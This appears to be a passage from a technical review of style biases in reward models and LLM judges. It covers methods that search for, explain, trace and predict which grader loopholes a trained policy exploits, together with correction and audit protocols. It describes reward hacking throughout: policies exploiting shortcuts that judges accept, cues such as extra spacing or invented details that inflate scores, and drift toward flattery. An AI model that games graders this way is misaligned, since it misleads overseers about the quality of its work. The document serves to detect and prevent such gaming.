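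3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the same versions as a stand-in for human judgement. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores it higher and Claude prefers the version without it.
4. A language model writes variations on the most promising attributes, and the cycle repeats.
5. The survivors go through the same test on new prompts, with rewriting models from three different companies.

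The search produced 17 candidates in seven of the topics. They included ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have searched for information, and adding an unsourced quotation from an official. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude.

The strangest candidate was triple spaces between words, since few developers would have thought to list spacing as a style feature. It began with a typo in a sampled answer, which led to the proposal that the reward model favored spelling errors. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 points, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. The early proposals probably survived because Claude so strongly preferred answers without them.

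Another bias concerned content. On questions about invented events, adding specific false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. For comparison, the heavier length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment subtracted about the same amount for 31 extra tokens.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested seven familiar formatting features. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. A search over mixed prompts could therefore miss a preference that matters on one topic.

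To test how much the first step misses, they planted biases towards affirmative openings, headers and lists by adding a bonus to the scores of answers that had them. The language model could often identify the planted attribute even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. Being weaker on rare cues is a serious limitation for a check done before training, because policies can amplify those cues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to about a quarter. At the starting rate, a sample of 100 answers would have only a one in three chance of containing any bold text. Writing variations helps, as the spacing example shows, but only if a related attribute turns up first.

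Because of Claude's role, the search can also miss biases that Claude shares with the reward model. If both favor polished wording, the search will count it as quality. Anyone testing an LLM judge this way would need a checker with different biases, and people to examine at least some of the pairs.

The method needs only the grader's outputs, so it should work on a commercial judge. It should also work on a controlled score, where it could look for attributes that still raise the score after the correction. But the researchers tested it only on Skywork reward models.

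### Explaining why one answer scored higher

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from pairs of answers instead of topics. They gave a language model two answers, told it which one scored higher, and trained it to describe specific behaviours that might explain the difference.

The researchers tested each explanation in both directions. For example, if the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to definite wording, a rewriting model makes the lower-scoring answer more definite, which should raise its score, and the higher-scoring answer less definite, which should lower its score. The researchers used explanations that passed both tests as preferred examples in DPO and the rest as rejected examples.

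After this training, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass, so a single explanation is only a hypothesis that needs further testing.

The researchers used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six potential biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some are very subtle. Their example of polished wording changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", a difference that can't be detected by counting formatting.

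Two language models rated the rewrites on 50 pairs, and their average ratings were above 9 out of 10. However, one of these models had also written the rewrites, and some of the published examples change more than the intended behaviour. In one, the rewriter was supposed to add an invitation to specify the type of wave, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points. Removing a similar invitation from the better answer lowered the score by only 0.3, so much of the rise may have come from deleting the question about the moon.

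He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the biases. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such cues, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on identifying the biases. The targeted data made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

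### Tracing a bias to its training data

A third method finds the examples that taught a reward model its bias. In *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the researchers estimated how the loss on a benchmark would respond if each training pair had slightly more weight. They call this response the pair's susceptibility:

$$\chi_j=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on part of a benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is over many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also do well on the benchmark, $\chi_j$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

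The researchers calculated this for the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. They then solved for weights that should raise accuracy on the Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, while lowering it on the Easy split. Retraining a 9-billion-parameter reward model with these weights raised accuracy on the Hard split from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it on the Easy split from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between the two splits fell from 45 to 17 percentage points, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

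The reweighting also made the model much worse at recognising good answers to prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. They noticed the problem because RM-Bench scores such prompts separately. The method can find the source of any bias that a benchmark measures, but it cannot reveal a cue that no benchmark tests. It also requires the training pairs and the model's weights, so it cannot be used on a commercial judge.

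### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A search may turn up dozens of biases, many of which a given policy would never learn. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether an audit before training could predict which bias a policy would exploit first. The judges marked answers to mathematics problems right or wrong by comparing them with a reference solution. The study looked at 14 kinds of answer that contained no real work but that some judges accepted anyway.

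For each kind, they measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The kind's exposure is the product of these two rates. Suppose training generates 256 answers per step. If 4% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, about six such answers earn a reward in each step. If 1.2% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, fewer than three earn a reward. The first kind has the higher exposure, although the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

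The unaltered policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 answers and did not exploit any of them within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates before starting GRPO. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrongly accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

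The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the policy's initial rate alone in two. The error rate was better at predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all than at identifying which it would exploit first. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

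In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, much as style control blocks a measured feature. Exposure predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. In two of the four, the blocked pattern was the one that had prevailed in the original run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, taking only 10 steps longer in one run and 20 in the other. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that blocking one pattern can lead a policy to exploit another, although the researchers had taught it these patterns.

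Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Few honest answers to a hard problem earn a reward, so GRPO gives an accepted shortcut about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. The closest equivalent of a hard problem for a style cue is probably a prompt on which the policy's answers hardly differ in quality.

A style cue usually adds points instead of turning a wrong verdict into a right one, but a similar calculation applies. If a share $p$ of answers contain a cue that adds $a$ points, and the cue is unrelated to anything else the judge rewards, its covariance with the reward is

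$$a\,p(1-p).$$

This is how fast the cue's share begins to rise as $1/\beta$ increases from zero. For rare cues it is nearly $p$ times $a$, the counterpart of exposure. A cue worth 0.2 points in 30% of answers therefore starts to spread about twice as fast as one worth 2 points in 1% of answers. The order reverses with stronger optimisation, and at $\beta=0.2$ the optimal policy uses the first cue in 54% of its answers and the second in more than 99%.

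Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in several runs, where a pattern with low initial exposure later replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often. An audit before training may therefore predict the first cue a policy exploits but miss the one it ends up using. How well this carries over to style is uncertain, because the experiments used one small policy, known patterns and judges that checked mathematical answers.

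### What a longer list costs

A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. If two features have correlation $\rho$, the sampling variance of each coefficient is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The margin of error is therefore about 2.3 times as wide at $\rho=0.9$ and about seven times as wide at $\rho=0.99$. The theory of Lamparth and colleagues assumes that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, but near-duplicates satisfy this assumption and still make the coefficients imprecise.

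In training, such an error can create a new incentive. Suppose a judge gives 0.2 points per bullet and nothing for line breaks, but nearly every bullet in the audit set has its own line. The regression might assign 0.5 points to each bullet and −0.3 to each line break. These add up to the correct 0.2, so the correction works well on the audit set. But the correction subtracts these amounts from the judge's score, so the policy gains 0.3 points for every line break without a bullet. A penalty on large coefficients would reduce the error by dividing the credit more evenly between the two features, and combining them into one would avoid estimating them separately.

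Corrections inside a reward model can also interact. Shinoda and colleagues had seven possible settings for each of five features, and they tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations. With the settings they chose, both reward models became slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though the number of paragraphs was one of the targeted features. They suspect that the edits for different features interfered with one another.

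Even when a classifier can label a cue, some of its labels will be wrong. LMArena relied on model-generated labels when it added tone to its regression. Suppose a judge gives one extra point for confident wording, half the answers are confident, and the classifier labels 80% of both confident and neutral answers correctly. The regression then estimates the bonus at only 0.6 points. Because the classifier also misses some confident answers and mislabels some neutral ones, the correction removes only 0.36 points of the advantage on average, leaving 0.64. A policy could also exploit the classifier by finding confident wordings that it labels as neutral, which would keep the full point.

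Adding features to the correction may also remove credit for quality. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B favoured direct answers and step-by-step explanations, both of which often help the reader. Even their sixth potential bias, precise statements of uncertainty, is desirable when the numbers are right. If a developer adds every behaviour that predicts a high score, the correction will eventually subtract much of what the judge got right. GRPO's usual standardisation would then magnify the remaining score differences, including those caused by any cue still missing from the correction.

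### What no list can rule out

A complete list of features would still not show which ones to remove. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different rewards can explain the same preference data, no matter how much data there is. For example, people may value hedging itself, or they may value it because careful answers contain it, and the data may fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires controlled edits, independent measures of quality or further assumptions.

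Testing cues one at a time can also miss combinations that affect the score. A formal tone and a claim of expertise might each leave a judge's score unchanged but raise it when they appear together. Ten yes-or-no cues have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a regression with one coefficient per cue has no terms for any of them.

A search of the starting policy's answers may find no trace of a habit that the policy develops during training, and a later search can find it only if the checker dislikes it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that correcting more features does not solve this problem if developers validate the correction only on a fixed audit set. Developers therefore also need to measure off-target features in the trained policy's own answers.

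## Testing the correction on the policy's own answers

A correction fitted by regression always passes the most obvious test. If an analyst subtracts the estimated effect of list items from the judge's scores and reruns the regression on the same audit set, the new coefficient for list items will be zero, just as subtracting the average from a set of numbers leaves an average of zero. This would happen with any judge, so it is no evidence that the correction will work on the different answers that a trained policy writes.

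The coefficient can be wrong on those answers if the judge's preference is not linear. The earlier judge adds half a point for each of the first four list items and nothing after that, and its correction was 0.25 points per item. If the trained policy writes lists of at most four items, the same regression on its corrected scores would give a coefficient of 0.25 instead of zero.

Even a coefficient that is correct on every set of answers does not guarantee a good training result. Lamparth and colleagues show that if the judge's score is an exact weighted sum of the features in the regression, the regression finds the same weights on any set of answers in which those features vary enough. But the effect of training also depends on which features occur together in the policy's answers, which an audit set written by other models does not measure.

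### RM-Bench and its three styles

Benchmarks for graders have the same limitation, because their answers are fixed too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Easy, Normal and Hard splits in several experiments above, controls style more carefully than most. It contains a good and a bad answer to each of about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Most of the answers came from GPT-4o, which tends to write at length and in markdown. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one.

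Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per prompt, three each in the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. In the Hard comparisons, the bad answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall average, was right 89.0% of the time on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On the Hard comparisons in mathematics, it was right 28.4% of the time. A reward model derived from SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter chat model, did better on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%).

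The rewriting may have changed more than style. In the safety section, the good answers averaged 385 tokens with markdown and 172 without it. Asterisks and header signs can hardly account for more than half of an answer's tokens, so GPT-4o probably also dropped some content.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts training results. They used four reward models trained on different preference data, and the policies that other researchers had trained on them with PPO. When a reward model had higher Hard accuracy on chat, its policy's scores tended to depend less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. That p-value corresponds to about twelve data points, so each reward model was probably counted three times, which makes the evidence weaker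 than the p-value implies.

### What no audit set can show

A better benchmark of the same kind would not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no accuracy, correlation or other statistic calculated from the audit answers is always enough to determine whether training on the controlled score will succeed, shift to another bias or overcorrect. This holds even if the developer knows every answer's judge score, controlled score, style features and true quality.

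Let $P_{\text{aud}}$ be the joint distribution of $(r, r_c, q, \Phi)$ on the audit set, where $r$ is the judge's score, $r_c$ the controlled score, $q$ true quality and $\Phi$ the vector of features. Let $B(P_{\text{aud}})$ be any benchmark score computed from it. For a fixed $\beta$, there are four reference policies with the same $P_{\text{aud}}$, and therefore the same $B$, but optimising on $r_c$ has a different outcome for each: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

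The proof keeps the judge, the correction and the audit set the same and varies only the reference policy. For example, the earlier judge rewards quality, lists and flattery with the score $r=q+s_1+0.6\,s_2$. Because the developer knows $q$ on the audit set, the regression recovers the judge's exact bias towards lists, and the correction leaves $r_c=q+0.6\,s_2$. The four reference policies differ only in how lists correlate with quality and with flattery in their answers. The table shows the average shifts from the reference at $\beta=1$, first for training on the judge's score and then for training on the controlled score.

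| Correlation of lists with quality | Correlation of lists with flattery | Quality | Flattery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.6 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.6 | Contaminated success |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.6 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.6 | Overcorrection |

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A correction that does well on an audit set may still be more likely to succeed than one that does badly. But there is some evidence of failures in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

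The proof also needs an audit set that stays the same when the reference policy changes, so it does not apply if the audit answers come from the reference policy itself. In that case a developer can predict the optimal policy's averages without training it, by weighting each reference answer to a prompt according to its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi\,e^{r_c/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_c/\beta}\big]}.$$

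This works only for light optimisation, because under stronger optimisation a few high-scoring answers carry nearly all the weight. In the Gaussian model, $n$ weighted answers are equivalent to about $n\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ unweighted ones. At a KL divergence of 1, a thousand answers are equivalent to about 135, but at 5, even 100,000 are equivalent to only about five. The prediction also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it leaves out any cue absent from the sample.

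### What the policies' answers add

A companion theorem shows which extra information is enough. Let $\pi$ be the policy optimised on the judge's score and $\pi'$ the one optimised on the controlled score, and define

$$\Delta Q=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q],\qquad \Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

$\Delta Q$ is the change in true quality, and $\Delta_j$ is the off-target drift in style feature $j$. A developer who can measure both on the two policies' answers can identify the outcome from the sign of $\Delta Q$ and whether the other spurious features drifted.

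The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same averages. The theorem is useful as a list of what to measure, but the measurements are difficult. They include true quality, which no one can observe directly, and they require a decision about which features are spurious. The guarantee also covers only the features that the developer tracks, so a policy that shows no drift in confidence or flattery may still have drifted in a feature that nobody measured.

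### Thirty papers on removing bias

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning for this kind of evidence, and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only when they re-tested the method. A method can still be useful even if quality falls in one setting. The activation edit, one of the five, improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models in the best-of-N experiment.

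Twelve other works evaluated optimised policies and reported better quality, but did not report drift across a stated list of other features. Their results could therefore reflect either a clean success or a gain that came with a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues add that even harmful substitution is possible, presumably because a biased grader can give higher scores when true quality has fallen. The remaining 13 works did not measure the effect on a policy's quality.

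None of the 30 papers measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded, which is the feature that changed when the GRPO experiment penalised length. The researchers classified the papers themselves, and when a paper gave no margin of error, they could judge a change only by its direction. But it takes little judgement to see whether a paper reports a feature, so the survey's main finding should be fairly reliable.

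### A protocol for a style-controlled judge

These results suggest how a developer could test a style-controlled judge before using it in a full training run. The main comparison is between two policies that start from the same reference model, one optimised on the judge's raw score and the other on the controlled score. Best-of-N selection takes little compute and can serve as a first version of the test. A short GRPO run should follow, since selection can only choose among answers that the reference already writes. Each condition needs several random seeds because runs with identical settings can produce very different results, as they seem to have done under the heavier length penalty.

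The developer should then compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference, because at a fixed $\beta$ the correction also weakens the reward, and this alone can change the verdict. At equal KL divergence, all four cases in the table above become contaminated successes. For example, the overcorrected policy's quality rises from 1.4 to 1.5 instead of falling to 1.0.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence also makes a fall in quality easier to interpret. If the correction removes exactly the judge's style bias, the controlled score is true quality plus any remaining biases. The optimal corrected policy has the highest average controlled score of any policy at that KL divergence, so if the raw-score policy has better quality there, the corrected policy must be getting more of its score from the remaining biases. This can happen when the correlations are stronger. For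 example, if lists have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and −0.6 with flattery, the correction lowers quality from 1.6 to about 1.4 at equal KL and raises flattery from 0 to 0.9. If the correction is inexact, a fall in quality could also mean that the analyst subtracted too much.

As alternatives, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the rescaling described earlier or a comparison at several values of $\beta$. But they note that some PPO programs divide rewards by their current standard deviation, which changes during training, so a scale fixed in advance does not hold. Matching by KL avoids this problem. The developer can save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot quality and every style feature against KL divergence. It helps to plot the divergence per token as well, because an answer's KL divergence adds up over its tokens. A policy that changes each token's probability as much as before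 but writes half as many tokens has half the divergence.

The next step is to measure the style of both policies' answers to prompts that neither has trained on. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a judge already corrected for length and markdown, the list should also include likely substitutes, such as very short paragraphs and capitals, and any cues found by a search. Detecting small changes requires large samples. The developer needs nearly 4,000 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of answers with some phrase. If the list has 20 features, one will typically appear to change by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so any drift needs confirmation on new prompts.

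The developer needs to measure quality with something other than the judge that supplied the reward. Where a program can check the answers, accuracy is the most reliable measure. For other questions, people can compare pairs of answers in random order without knowing which policy wrote which. These graders still see the layout, so their preferences about it affect their verdicts. The developer can have a second group compare versions rewritten in a single neutral style, but someone has to check that the rewriting preserved the content. If the corrected policy's answers win when rewritten but lose in their original form, their content has probably improved and their presentation has become worse.

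Human grading can be very noisy on difficult material. Lamparth and colleagues cite Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026), who had three psychiatrists rate the same answers with a shared rubric. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to incompatible clinical approaches. Adding raters would not remove such disagreements, so the developer has to decide whose judgement of quality counts.

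Finally, the developer should repeat the whole comparison with a reference policy from a different model family, because the choice of reference alone can determine the result. If both references give the same result, the correction is less likely to depend on the characteristics of one model, but two references are a small sample and a third could give a different result.

### Refitting the coefficients during training

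A developer could update the correction during training instead of testing a fixed one. For example, every hundred steps a program would collect the policy's latest answers, run the regression again and use the new coefficients for the next hundred steps. This addresses the problem of the policy moving into a range where the old estimate is wrong. For the judge that stops rewarding additional list items after the fourth, refitting on answers with zero to four items would raise the correction from 0.25 to the correct 0.5 points per item.

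Refitting can also make the correction worse. Suppose a policy began training on the raw score and now writes at least four list items in every answer, and the judge gives no extra credit for items beyond the fourth. The regression then finds a coefficient of zero and the program subtracts nothing, even though an answer without a list would still score two points lower than an equally good one with four items. To prevent this, the developer can keep some of the reference model's answers in every refit, or ask the policy for a few answers in plain prose.

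Refitting the regression, however often, does not detect a cue that is missing from it. In the linear example where lists and flattery have a correlation of 0.5, training on the controlled score raises flattery by 0.45. The trained policy's answers are more flattering on average, but the correlations are the same as before. The new regression therefore gives the same coefficient for lists, 1.3, and does not show that flattery has increased. Lamparth and colleagues warn that when developers correct one bias after another, each round may leave behind the bias that the next has to remove.

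A changing correction also makes the training curves harder to read, because a reward of 7 at step 500 may not mean the same as a reward of 7 at step 100. The developer can track the difference by scoring a fixed set of saved answers with each new version. If the controlled score rises while independent grades stay flat, the policy has probably found a cue that the regression omits.

### Whether a second judge would notice

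Human grading is slow. One or more other language models could do the checking faster, but this only helps if the models make different mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that judges from four laboratories often made the same mistakes, although the study covered factual correctness, not style.

The researchers used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one that it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly every question. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

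The strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve such questions correctly among its 750 training questions, and one judge rejected eleven of these answers. On questions outside its training set, the trained policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before training. When Yue and Vance changed only a more lenient grader's verdicts on those twelve answers, the rate of these refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The policies' overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss, which is a good reason to break down off-target drift by type of question.

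The questions come from PopQA. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When one judge accepted a correct answer, at least two of the others rejected it only 17% to 29% of the time. Some of the overlap in rejections comes from strictness alone. If the judges had been just as strict but had made their errors independently, the 76% to 88% would have been about 45% for one policy's answers and a little over 60% for the other's.

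A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. When the panel was also set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two trained policies refused to answer on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. But the panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, and at a more lenient setting it rejected only two to four of the twelve. A less strict panel might therefore do much less harm, though the researchers did not train a policy with one.

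Some graders did not have the blind spot. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, as the judge never refused to name a capital they had known. The same was true of policies trained with one of the small judges at its normal setting when that judge could see the correct answer. A second judge is therefore a better check if it is much stronger than the first or has a reference solution.

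How far this applies to style is uncertain, because Yue and Vance did not test open-ended answers or formatting. They did find that a preference about the form of an answer carried over easily to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers even if they were wrong, the policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Judges can also share a preference for formatting, since four of the five in *Judging the Judges* strongly favoured markdown. A panel of those four would approve a policy's bullet points almost as reliably as any one of them. GPT-4o was close to neutral and would have been a more useful second judge for layout, but finding that out in advance would have required matched pairs of answers.
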